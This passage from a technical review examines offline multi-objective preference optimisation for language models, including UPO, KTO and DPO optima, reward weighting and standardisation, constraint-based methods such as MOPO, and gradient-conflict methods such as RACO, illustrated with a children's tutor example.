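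The main attraction of this design is that the auxiliary reward can override a label that opposes it, which the margin loss can never do on a single pair. Suppose the file holds only one pair for the sky question, in which an adult chose the complete answer A over the plain answer B. The preference loss is DPO, with α = 2, β = 1, γ = 0.5 and V = 0.3. At the start, DPO pushes log π(A) up and log π(B) down, each with a strength of 0.5. The second loss pushes both up, A by 0.5 · e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.27 and B by 0.5 · e^1.4 ≈ 2.03. The total upward push is 0.77 for A and 1.53 for B. Since the probabilities must sum to one, B rises and A falls, despite the label.

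### Whether the sum of the losses has the intended optimum

The journal version includes a theorem that UPO's optimum is π*. The proof assumes that the preference loss maximises the expected preference reward, and it adds a penalty of β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_r*). This gives the standard penalised objective with π_r* as the reference model, whose solution is π_r* · exp(r_p/β), as intended. The proof is sound under these assumptions, but the algorithm does not satisfy them.

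The first problem is that DPO's optimum already includes a KL penalty towards π_ref. If we represent the preference loss by its penalised objective, the policy is penalised for its distance from both π_ref and π_r*. With both penalties at strength 1, the solution is proportional to the square root of π_ref · π_r* · exp(r_p), which is π_ref · exp((r_p + 2R)/2) in the running example. The three products are 0.824, 0.815 and 0.121, which normalise to (0.47, 0.46, 0.07). The tutor would give the complete and the plain answer about equally often, although it should prefer the plain one by about 5 to 3. This is the same as doubling β, so a designer can correct it by giving each penalty a strength of 0.5 and doubling α in the formula for π_r*.

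The theorem also uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_r*), whereas the algorithm uses the forward one, KL(π_r* ‖ π_θ), which needs no samples from the policy. Each divergence on its own is smallest at π_r*, but they lead to different policies when added to another loss, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other.

Finally, the algorithm uses the preference file in place of responses from π_ref. If the file held A, B and C equally often, the target of the weighted imitation would be (0.11, 0.79, 0.11) instead of (0.17, 0.76, 0.07). The poor answer C gets more probability because the second loss imitates rejected responses as well as chosen ones, with weights that depend only on R.

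We can also minimise the actual sum of losses for the running example, using DPO as the preference loss and γ = 0.5. We sample pairs of responses from the reference model and give them noisy labels that follow Bradley-Terry probabilities.

| Policy (α = 2, β = 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Auxiliary reward alone, π_r* | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Intended optimum, π* | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
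| Two KL penalties of strength 1 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Minimum of the actual losses | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The last row is close to the target for A and B, but C is more than twice as likely as it should be. Changing γ does not remove this error, because C stays above 0.04 as γ grows from zero and the minimum moves from the first row of the table to the second. The correct policy makes C rare because C is worse than A on preference and worse than B on readability, and multiplying the two factors compounds these disadvantages. Adding the losses produces something closer to an average. UPO is therefore better understood as an adjustable compromise between two training signals than as a method with a known optimum.

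### The proof that KTO shares DPO's optimum

The main experiments use KTO as the preference loss, so the theorem also depends on KTO having the same optimum as DPO. KTO maximises the average of the values v, and the proof that this leads to DPO's optimum assumes equal numbers of good and bad ratings.

The proof applies Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the inverse of σ, to each v before averaging. The reference point then cancels, leaving half the difference between the average implicit reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones. Ψ is increasing, so it preserves the order of individual values, but not always the order of averages. Suppose one policy gives two ratings the values 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.15. The first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.57. After Ψ is applied to each value, the second has the higher average, 1.43 against 0.41.

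The transformed expression also has no maximum. Raters mostly reject C, so training could raise the expression without limit by moving C's probability towards zero. The optimum of RLHF and DPO gives C a positive probability, so it can't maximize this expression. The theorem does not cover the experiments that used KTO, though KTO may still be a good choice in practice.

### The main results

Badrinath and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. They trained each model for a single pass through a combination of the Helpful and Harmless dataset, OpenAssistant, and SHP, which contains preferences drawn from Reddit. The auxiliary reward was 5% readability and 95% safety. The readability reward falls linearly from 1 at a fourth-grade reading level to 0 at a ninth-grade level. The safety reward came from a public classifier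 that estimates the probability of six kinds of offence, such as threats and insults.

The safety formula in the 2024 draft takes the maximum over the six categories of one minus the probability. As written, it scores a response by its least offensive category, so a violent threat with no sexual content would get a nearly perfect score. This may be a misprint, and the journal version gives each category its own reward.

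For 512 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answer with the chosen response in the data. The judge score is the percentage of comparisons the model won. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Method | Judge score | Violations on the 10% most unsafe prompts | Readability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4 | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| KTO | 20.2 | 45.7% | 0.27 |
| UPO | 32.3 | 28.2% | 0.51 |

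Offline PPO trained on preferences alone had an average judge score of 31.7. With about 2,560 comparisons per method, each average has a margin of error of nearly two points. UPO and offline PPO are therefore tied on this measure, and UPO's lead over the starting model is small. Its lead over KTO is large but comes mostly from the weaker models, based on the scores in the 2024 draft, which has nearly the same averages.

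| Judge score in the 2024 draft | Mean of three Pythia models | Mean of two LLaMA models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.1 | 39.9 |
| KTO | 7.4 | 39.7 |
| Offline PPO | 22.8 | 44.4 |
| UPO | 24.1 | 43.0 |

Nearly nine tenths of UPO's total lead over KTO comes from Pythia, where KTO made the models much worse than before. Badrinath and colleagues attribute this to rambling. On the largest Pythia model, KTO's median answer was more than five times as long as the chosen response, while UPO's answers were about as long as the chosen ones. The judge's instructions penalised unnecessary length, so avoiding rambling would alone explain a large gain.

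The readability result has a similar explanation. UPO scored 0.51, far above KTO's 0.27 but close to the starting model's 0.49, so it prevented a loss of readability but improved readability little, if at all. In the draft, 25.7% of UPO's answers were above the ninth-grade level on average, compared with 25.4% for the starting model. A form of imitation that marks each training response as good or bad did better, at 23.4%, without a readability reward.

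UPO clearly improved on the starting model only in safety. The gap is smaller on the full set of test prompts, where UPO's violation rate was 2.21%, compared with 2.72% for the starting model and 3.34% for KTO. Offline PPO reached 2.52% without a safety reward, so part of the improvement over the starting model may not require one. The same classifier was used for both the training reward and the test result.

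### Other base methods, weights and settings

UPO also works with DPO as its preference loss. These are the results for LLaMA-13B.

| Method | Judge score | Violations on the 10% most unsafe prompts | Readability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 50.2% | 0.29 |
| MODPO | 38.8 | 46.8% | 0.29 |
| UPO with DPO | 45.1 | 27.0% | 0.43 |
| UPO with KTO | 44.4 | 23.8% | 0.51 |
| Offline PPO with auxiliary rewards | 44.1 | 28.0% | 0.47 |

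Adding the second loss to DPO nearly halved the violations and raised the other two scores, so the benefit does not depend on KTO. Offline PPO with the same rewards performed about as well as UPO, given margins of error of four to five points on the first two measures. On these results, UPO's main advantages over offline PPO are that it needs less compute and, according to Badrinath and colleagues, has fewer sudden failures in training.

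Some of the other comparisons in the 2024 draft are unreliable. Its MODPO run produced only German and got a judge score of 0, while the journal version's run scored 38.8 after some tuning. The draft also tested a weighted form of KTO, which multiplies the loss on a chosen response by 1 − γR and the loss on a rejected one by 1 + γR. This was meant to reduce the loss when R is high, but R is fixed for each stored response, so the factors only change how much that response counts. A safe chosen response counts for less than an unsafe one, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted. This baseline's weak result is therefore no evidence against sensible weighting.

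In the paper's most relevant experiment for the tutor, Badrinath and colleagues set the safety weight to zero and used readability as the only auxiliary reward. LLaMA-13B then wrote at an average grade level of 7.0, compared with 9.2 after KTO, and 40% fewer answers exceeded the ninth-grade level. The readability reward rose by 107%. The judge score was 47.1, against 41.8 for KTO. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that simpler language made the answers worse.

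The draft also varied the settings for LLaMA-13B and measured the violation rate on the 5% most unsafe prompts and the share of answers above the ninth-grade level. Its λ multiplies the advantage in the exponent and corresponds to α/β in the formula above.

| Setting | Judge score | Safety violations | Above ninth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.3 | 43.0 | 10.1% | 25.2% |
| γ = 0.5, λ = 5 (default) | 44.4 | 10.5% | 24.4% |
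| λ = 8.5 | 44.8 | 8.5% | 24.8% |
| λ = 10 | 43.1 | 14.8% | 23.2% |

All these differences are within the margins of error of about four or five points. Badrinath and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, which is fair, since none of the runs diverged. But λ controls how strongly the loss distinguishes good from bad responses, and doubling it had no measurable effect. A designer who wants to control the trade-off needs a setting that changes the results.

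### Reward or imitation

Given the insensitivity to λ, UPO may help mainly because it adds imitation, whatever the weights. Imitation could counteract a known side effect of preference training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, say that methods which contrast good and bad responses are widely observed to lower the absolute likelihood of the example responses. The model can then drift towards text that resembles neither. Reasoning Preference Optimization, an earlier remedy, uses no reward weights. It adds a length-normalised imitation term to DPO so that the probability of good solutions does not fall, according to *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

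UPO's distance from plain imitation depends on the size of the factor in the exponent, which the journal version leaves unclear. The list of settings gives a temperature of 0.5, and the printed code multiplies the advantage by a variable called temperature. Elsewhere in the appendix, an analysis of random rewards gives α/β = 5 for the experiments. The larger value is more plausible because the settings also list α = 0.5, which gives a factor of 5 if β is 0.1, and because the run with λ = 5 in the draft's tests has exactly the same scores as the main result. The table shows how much the weights of two responses to one prompt can differ under each reading.

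| Largest difference between two responses | Factor 0.5 | Factor 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1 against R = 0 | 1.65 times | 148 times |
| Safety alone, at its weight of 0.95 | 1.61 times | 116 times |
| Readability alone, at its weight of 0.05 | 1.03 times | 1.28 times |

With a factor of 0.5, the second loss was close to plain imitation on every response. With a factor of 5, an unsafe response could receive almost no weight, but readability still had little effect on the weights. Fewer than 5% of the responses in the data were unsafe, so most responses had nearly equal weights in either case. At these settings, UPO resembles ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset with the worst responses removed.

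Length may have mattered more than readability. Because the code divides each log-probability by the length of the response, the imitation loss on its own is minimized by probabilities proportional to the weight divided by the length. A 50-token answer therefore gets four times the relative weight of a 200-token answer, while a perfect readability score increases the relative weight by a factor of at most 1.28. Dividing by length may have helped keep answers short, although nobody has tested its effect separately.

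A rough calculation suggests that even a weak imitation loss can stabilise KTO. With β = 0.1, KTO initially pushes the log-probability of a rejected response down with a strength of 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.025. For a 100-token response with a weight of 1, the imitation loss pushes it up with a strength of 0.5/100 = 0.005, one fifth as much. KTO's push weakens as the implicit reward falls, but the imitation push doesn't, so the two balance when the implicit reward is about 2.9 below the reference point. The response then stops losing probability, whereas under KTO alone it would keep losing it, though more and more slowly.

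The decisive control would give every response the same weight and report all three measures. Badrinath and colleagues did not run it, but they ran a similar test in which they replaced R with a random number between 0 and 1, so the weights varied widely but were unrelated to response quality. With random rewards, LLaMA-13B got a judge score of 47.4, compared with 44.8 for the real rewards in the same table and 41.8 for KTO. The difference between random and real rewards is within the margin of error, so the gain in judge score does not need an informative reward. Badrinath and colleagues explain the result by saying that the second loss still amounts to noisy fine-tuning on both chosen and rejected responses.

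They report no safety or readability scores for the random run, although those would show what the reward adds. If readability had stayed near 0.51, imitation would be enough to explain that result too. UPO reached 0.51 on LLaMA-13B with a readability weight of only 0.05, which hints indirectly that it would have. Training on readability alone raised the readability reward 107% above KTO's, to about 0.56 if KTO's score on this model was close to its five-model average of 0.27. On this estimate, most of the improvement from KTO to the best readability score required almost no readability reward.

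Other results show that the reward has some effect. Badrinath and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B with various splits between safety and readability and measured how closely each score followed its weight. The correlation was 0.75 for readability and 0.48 for safety. Imitation with equal weights would produce no such correlation, because changing the split would not change the training. For offline PPO with auxiliary rewards, the correlations were −0.24 and 0.53, and for DRO they were 0.00 and 0.11. These correlations don't measure the size of the effect, however, since a score can follow its weight closely while moving only slightly.

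The draft's results with the second loss alone are also hard to explain by imitation. This run dropped the preference loss and gave chosen responses an extra reward of 1. On LLaMA-13B, safety violations fell to 5.8% and answers above the ninth-grade level fell to 12.5%, each about half the starting model's rate. The judge score also fell, from 41.4 to 30.6, and Badrinath and colleagues attribute the better safety and readability largely to less helpful answers. The run does not isolate the auxiliary reward, because the extra reward and the correction for length also changed the weights.

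Imitation most likely produced most of the gain in judge score and restored the readability lost under KTO. The reward probably accounts for some of the improvement in safety, where the weights differ most and UPO did better than the starting model. The reward can also improve readability when its weight is large. A readability weight of 0.05 would be a poor choice for the tutor's makers. The first baseline for them to run is their preference loss plus plain imitation, which takes almost no work to set up.

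No independent replication of UPO seems to have appeared by October 2026. Research on the same problem has continued with different methods. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, treats the trade-off between several preference objectives as a constrained optimisation problem. It alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers that enforce the constraints, and estimates every term from a fixed dataset.

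## Combining several extra rewards: weights, scales, limits and conflicts

Designers usually build the auxiliary reward R from several scores. UPO's main experiments used a weighted sum, also called a linear scalarisation: R = 0.05 · readability + 0.95 · safety. Badrinath and colleagues chose these weights by intuition and did not tune them. They favoured safety because they considered it more important to prevent harmful text. They mention that equal weights gave a higher judge score but less safety. The tutor's makers face the same choice of weights once they add a safety classifier to their readability formula.

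### Why equal weights are rarely equal

Suppose another reward scores how detailed each answer to the sky question is, and only A counts as detailed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detail scores are (1, 0, 0) and the readability scores are (0, 1, 0). Without the preference reward, and with β = 1 and a weight of one half on each score, the best policy is (0.54, 0.33, 0.13). If detail is scored from 0 to 10 instead, the best policy becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.00), even though the answers are the same.

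The same thing happens across a whole file. If two independent rewards are normally distributed and one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, their equally weighted sum ranks a random pair of responses the same way as the wider reward 97% of the time. It agrees with the narrower reward 53% of the time, barely above chance.

In a later experiment, Badrinath and colleagues added a reward for brevity, which falls from 1 for an empty answer to 0 at the model's maximum length. If that maximum is 2,048 tokens, cutting 100 tokens raises the brevity reward by about 0.05, while lowering the reading level by one grade raises the reading-level reward by 0.2. With equal weights, lowering the reading level by one grade would count as much as cutting about 410 tokens, which a designer probably would not intend.

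Rare events cause a different problem. Fewer than 5% of the responses in UPO's data were unsafe. If safety is 0 for 5% of responses and 1 for the rest, its standard deviation is 0.22, fairly close to the 0.29 of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. But two randomly chosen responses have the same safety score about 90% of the time, and the weight on safety makes no difference for those pairs.

### Standardising each reward

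The usual remedy is to standardise each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average does not affect the best policy, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally. Dividing a reward R by its standard deviation s only changes its weight, because a weight of 0.5 on R/s is the same as a weight of 0.5/s on R. Standardising therefore gives the weights a common unit, but the designer still has to choose them.

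Standardising makes each example of a harm count more heavily the rarer that harm is in the data. If 5% of responses are unsafe, each one gets a standardised score of −4.4; if 0.1% are, each gets −32. This extra weight may be right for real threats but not for a classifier's false alarms.

Before dividing a reward by its standard deviation, it is better to subtract each prompt's average reward and then compute one standard deviation over the whole file, because only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy. For example, readability might have a standard deviation of 0.3 over the whole file, mainly because some questions are harder to explain than others, but only 0.1 among answers to one question. Dividing by 0.3 would give readability a third of the intended influence.

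GDPO, an on-policy method from 2026, addresses a related problem that arises when the model generates a group of responses to each prompt. A common procedure adds up each response's rewards and then standardises the totals within the group. In a group of two, totals of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, and so do totals of 0 and 2, so a response that is better on two goals gets no more credit than one that is better on only one. GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages are ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second.

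Scaling each reward before adding also works on fixed data, but scaling within each group does not. Preference files typically hold two responses per prompt, and standardising two different numbers always gives −1 and +1, so readability scores of 0.50 and 0.51 would be scaled to the same values as 0 and 1. DRO and gap regression depend on the true size of each gap, which this scaling removes. They also work on raw totals, so they don't have the problem that GDPO solves. Scaling is simpler offline in one respect, because the file's averages and spreads stay the same throughout training.

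### Rewards that level off

Even after scaling, a response can make up for a serious failing on one reward with an extreme score on another. In 2024, Wang and others proposed replacing each reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is a reference score that marks an acceptable response. This function is nearly flat for scores well above r₀ and nearly linear for scores well below it. Going from 3 to 5 points above r₀ adds 0.04, while going from 3 points below to 1 point below adds 1.74.

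Suppose one answer scores 5 and −2 relative to r₀ on two measures, and another scores 1 and 1. The plain sum ranks the lopsided answer higher, 3 to 2. After the transform log σ(r − r₀), the balanced answer scores higher, −0.63 to −2.13. If σ(r − r₀) is the probability that a response is good enough on one measure, then the sum of the logarithms is the log-probability that it is good enough on all of them, assuming independence. MINT ranks by the lowest score for a similar purpose, but the transform also gives each gap a meaningful size.

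UPO's readability score also levels off at both ends. Texts at tenth-grade and university level both score 0, so the reward doesn't increase when a model simplifies university-level text to tenth-grade level. Applying the log-sigmoid transform to the grade level itself would keep nearly the full slope in that range.

### How closely results follow the weights

When Badrinath and colleagues varied the split between safety and readability, UPO's scores correlated with their weights at 0.48 for safety and 0.75 for readability. With offline PPO and DRO, at least one score did not track its weight. UPO's weights explain about 23% of the variation in safety and 56% in readability. If the sweep had ten settings, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.48 about one time in six, and one as strong as 0.75 about one time in eighty. Readability probably responds to its weight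 under UPO, but the evidence that safety does is weak.

UPO's exponential weights may explain part of this. If α/β is 5, which is the more plausible reading of the settings, an unsafe response has 8% of a safe one's influence at a safety weight of 0.5 and 1% at 0.95. The unsafe response contributes little to training in either case, so changing the weight within this range has little further effect.

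Badrinath and colleagues call the correlations moderate and acknowledge that inexact tuning can add to training costs. They also found that readability and brevity tended to rise together under UPO. Rewards that favour the same answers reinforce each other, so a weight of 0.3 on each may act almost like a weight of 0.6 on short, plain text.

### Whether weighted sums miss part of the front

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* argues that training on a weighted sum misses large parts of the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

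For a single prompt, we can check this by plotting each answer to the sky question by its preference reward and its readability, which puts A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, 0). A policy's expected rewards are the average of these points, weighted by the probability the policy gives each answer, so the expected rewards of all possible policies fill the triangle between the points. The triangle is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum, so in principle weighted sums can reach the whole front.

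However, the front here is the straight edge from A to B. Without a KL penalty, equal weights make every point on that edge equally good, and any other weights make the best policy always A or always B, so a sweep over the weights would find only the two ends. With the penalty, each set of weights has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly as the weights change.

With a weak penalty, the change is still abrupt. At β = 1, raising α from 0 to 3 increases B's share of the combined probability of A and B from 18% to 82%. At β = 0.1, the same increase happens between α = 0.9 and α = 1.2, so a coarse sweep of α would probably skip that range.

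A network with limited capacity can't represent every mixture of policies, so some of the best trade-offs it can achieve between rewards may not maximize any weighted sum of them. Training may also stop before reaching the best policy for the chosen weights.

The evidence in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* comes from a toy problem in which the prompt x and the response y are numbers between 0 and 1. In one version, the rewards are e^x + √y − y and −sin x − y². Varying the weights moves the best response smoothly from 0 to 1/4, which covers the whole Pareto front. A policy trained with one fixed set of weights shows only one trade-off, but this limit comes from fixing the weights, not from using a weighted sum.

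In the other version, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). For any one prompt, the best response under a weighted sum is now always 0 or 1, so the sum does miss every response in between. But those responses earn less than a policy that mixes 0 and 1 can earn on average. At x = 0, the response 0.5 earns rewards of 0.25 and −0.41, while a policy that answers 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.25 and −0.17.

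The designer may not care about the average, because a plain answer to one child doesn't help another child who gets a dense one. If every answer has to be reasonably readable, the designer needs a reward that penalises poor scores more steeply, such as the log-sigmoid, rather than a better search for the Pareto front.

### Floors instead of weights

A designer can also maximise one objective and set minimum levels for the others. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* argues for this partly because people rarely know what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" mean in practice. A minimum such as "at least half the answers should be plain" is easier to interpret.

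In the running example, this means maximising E[r_p] − β · KL subject to E[R] ≥ 0.5. The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price for falling short of the floor, and maximises

E[r_p] + λ · (E[R] − 0.5) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For a fixed λ, this is the weighted sum with α = λ, minus a constant. After each policy update, the trainer multiplies the shortfall 0.5 − E[R] by a step size and adds the result to λ, never letting λ go below zero. If β = 1, the step size is 2 and the trainer solves for the policy exactly each time, λ starts at 0, then takes the values 0.65, 1.08, 1.32 and 1.44, and approaches 1.56, where the policy is (0.47, 0.50, 0.03).

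The final λ measures how quickly the penalised preference objective falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor from 0.50 to 0.51 would lower the objective by about 0.016. With a floor of 0.1, which training on preferences alone already meets, λ would stay at zero and the readability reward would have no effect. The scale of the readability scores also no longer affects the policy, because multiplying every score and the floor by ten only makes λ a tenth as large.

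A constrained method of this kind therefore searches for a weight automatically, and its result is still the optimum of a weighted sum. This weakens the claim that constrained methods can reach policies that weighted sums cannot, at least for policies without capacity limits.

The search can fail if λ moves too fast. In the example, a step size of 10 makes λ jump between 0 and 3.27 indefinitely, while the share of plain answers swings between 17% and 85%. Agnihotri (2025), lead author of the constrained method, warns in the dissertation *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints poorly.

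Liu, Sun and Zheng applied the same idea to DPO in 2024, combining it with updates to a multiplier for a safety limit. Any such method needs an estimate of how safe or readable the current policy's answers are on average. Strictly offline training can't generate fresh answers, which would give the best estimate, so it has to reweight the stored responses. This estimate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data.

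### How MOPO estimates and enforces its floors

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO) handles the uncertainty with a cautious estimate. Before averaging the stored responses, it shifts their proportions to make the policy look as bad as possible within a fixed KL distance of the original. MOPO uses comparisons, so its floors apply to win rates on the secondary objectives, but the same principle holds for rewards.

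Suppose the policy gives B half the time and B makes up 30% of the file, its reference proportion. The ordinary estimate of readability is 0.5. Reducing B's share of the file to 25%, a KL distance of only about 0.006, lowers the estimate to 0.42. The policy would have to give B 60% of the time for the cautious estimate to reach 0.5.

Anyone implementing MOPO should check two of the printed formulas. The practical loss for this estimate lacks a minus sign in its exponent, which turns the lower bound into an upper bound, about 0.59 in the example. The formula for the best policy also leaves out the condition that probabilities sum to one. It multiplies each response's reference probability by

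exp((p + λq)/τ − 1),

where p and q are the response's chances of beating a random stored response on the main and secondary objectives, and τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1, λ = 0 and ties counted as half a win, the running example gives a readability "win rate" of 48 instead of the true 0.38. Every possible floor would seem to hold. Normalising the probabilities before checking the floors avoids this error.

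MOPO's practical algorithm also resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the policy reached. With a fraction of 0.9, a score that dropped to its floor five times in a row would end at 59% of its starting level. A designer who needs a firm limit should therefore set it as an absolute number. At the same intervals, the algorithm replaces the reference model with a recent policy, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its original starting point. The last step is ordinary weighted imitation of the stored responses.

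In one test, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on three objectives and scored its answers to 2,000 prompts with reward models.

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM, one model conditioned on the weights | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
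| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

MOPO outperformed every method except PARM on all three measures, and PARM scored higher than MOPO on harmlessness. Differences were smaller in tests on pairs of objectives. With the small model phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.28 and 0.24, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 over five runs.

These results don't settle whether to discard pairs on which the objectives disagree. In the table, DPO trained on only the agreeing pairs beat MODPO, which used all the pairs. With another model, OpenChat, DPO on agreeing pairs scored lower than MODPO on both helpfulness (0.28 against 0.35) and harmlessness (0.26 against 0.33). The two methods differ in more than their data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of discarding pairs.

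### When gradients conflict

Even with suitable weights, a training step can improve one objective and worsen another. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that a small step against either gradient raises the other loss.

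Suppose a network has two parameters, and two losses have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The inner product of the gradients is −1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gradient is g₀ = (0.6, 0.2). A small step against g₀ lowers the first loss at a rate of 0.6 but raises the second at a rate of 0.4, even though a small step against (1, 2) would lower both.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that searches for such directions. RACO gives each objective its own preference labels and its own DPO loss, so it needs no reward model. It builds on CAGrad, an earlier method that picks the direction that most improves the worst-off objective, among those within a distance c · ‖g₀‖ of the weighted gradient g₀. To do this, CAGrad adds a correction of that length to g₀, in the direction of a mixture p₁g₁ + p₂g₂.

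With c = 0.8, the mixture in the example is p = (0.22, 0.78), and both losses fall at the same rate. Chen and colleagues consider this an overcorrection, because the designer gave the second objective a weight of only 0.2. RACO caps each component of the mixture at the designer's weight for that objective, which gives (0.22, 0.20), and then rescales the correction to its full length.

| Update | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
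|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| CAGrad | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| RACO | −0.66 | −0.05 |

The cap does not always help. Chen and colleagues used c = 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. At that value, the mixture for the same two gradients is (0, 1). Capping it gives (0, 0.2), which points in the same direction, and the rescaling then restores the full length. RACO and CAGrad therefore make the same update, and the second loss still rises slightly, at a rate of 0.04.

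Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a Pareto-critical point, where no small step lowers every loss, and that this point is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. Any advantage over minimizing the weighted loss directly must therefore come from the path RACO takes during training, which can lead to a better stationary point or, if training stops early, a better policy. RACO requires a separate gradient for each objective at every step.

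The first RACO experiment used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with human labels for quality and automatic labels that favoured the shorter summary. The two labels disagreed on 60% of the pairs. The experiment compared RACO with training on the plain weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, another offline method. With unequal weights, those two methods mostly improved the objective with more weight and harmed the other, while RACO improved both. RACO had the best trade-offs at all five weightings, for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

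The test measured σ of the difference in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected summary. When the two objectives' labels disagree on a pair, their scores add up to 1, so no method can improve both. If 60% of the test pairs conflicted, the two averages could add up to at most 1.4, and any joint improvement must have come from the other 40%. This suggests that RACO works partly by emphasising what the objectives have in common, without discarding the conflicting pairs.

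The second experiment trained four Qwen and Gemma models on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two baselines, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, and more than half in five of the eight match-ups. The percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons per match-up, which would mean a margin of error of nearly eight points, so many of these results are close to ties.

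### One model for many weightings

Every method so far fixes the weights or floors in advance, so a tutor for children and one for their teachers would need separate training runs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares ways to avoid this.

One option is to train a separate model for each objective and combine them afterwards. Rewarded Soups averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights assigned to their objectives. Multi-Objective Decoding combines their next-token probabilities instead, which requires running every model for each generated token.

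Raising each policy's probabilities for complete responses to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and normalising gives exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. In the running example, the preference-only policy is (0.78, 0.17, 0.04) and the readability-only policy for 2R is (0.17, 0.76, 0.07). Combining them with equal weights gives (0.47, 0.46, 0.07), the best policy for half of r_p plus half of 2R. Doing this token by token is only approximate, because it normalises the probabilities at every token.

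Averaging parameters would also be exact if the network's raw scores for responses depended linearly on its parameters. This is roughly true for small changes from a shared starting model but may fail for larger ones. In the safety experiment by Zhou and colleagues, parameter averaging gave worse trade-offs than using MODPO to train a separate model for each weighting.

Another option is to train one model that reads the weights from its prompt, for example in a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Unlike Rewards-in-Context, which uses target scores, this doesn't require the designer to know the range of each reward. The model can be trained on a fixed file of stored pairs. For each pair, the trainer draws random weights, writes them into the prompt, computes the combined gap in reward and applies gap regression. The same pair can reappear with different weights, so the tutor learns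 to favour A when the prompt emphasises detail and B when it emphasises readability.

The weights can also depend on the prompt. Preference Orchestrator, a method from 2025, infers them from each prompt, so safety could get more weight for a question about medicines than for one about the sky. This doesn't complicate the formula for the best policy, since the weights are the same for all responses to a prompt. But a network that learned its weights from the adults' choices would probably give readability too little weight, because the adults did too.

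A model that takes the weights as input still needs a good selection of weights during training. Lee and colleagues found that weights concentrated near equal splits worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same choice collapsed the range of trade-offs, and weights nearer the extremes restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that sum to one. During training, it shifts that distribution towards weights for which the current policy earns a low weighted reward.

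Lee and colleagues report the best trade-offs on most of their tasks with up to three objectives. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half the time of the fastest alternative and about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each weighting. MAESTRO is on-policy because it measures the rewards of newly generated responses.

A low weighted reward doesn't always mean the policy needs more training. Suppose one answer scores (1, 0) on two objectives and another scores (0, 1). A perfect policy earns 0.9 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.5 with equal weights. MAESTRO would keep shifting towards equal weights even though the policy had nothing left to learn there. An offline version could instead look for the weights with the largest gap-regression loss, since a perfect policy would have zero loss at any weights.

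## How training becomes unstable or goes astray

The optima worked out so far show where training should end, provided that it reaches the minimum of its loss and that this minimum describes a good tutor. Some runs never reach the minimum because they become numerically unstable, and the loss jumps or becomes NaN ("not a number"), which is how software records an undefined result. In other runs, the loss falls steadily but the model still gets worse. This second failure is more dangerous because the training log shows no sign of it.

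### Ratios that explode

A-LoL and offline PPO weight each response by the product of its per-token probability ratios. If the policy gives every token of a 500-token answer 1% more probability than the reference model does, the product is 1.01^500, or about 145. With 1% less per token, it is about 0.007. Real token ratios lie on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel, but the product can still be far from 1. If their logarithms scatter independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1·√500 ≈ 2.2, so products of about 9 or 1/9 are common. Over 2,000 tokens, the corresponding factor is nearly 90.

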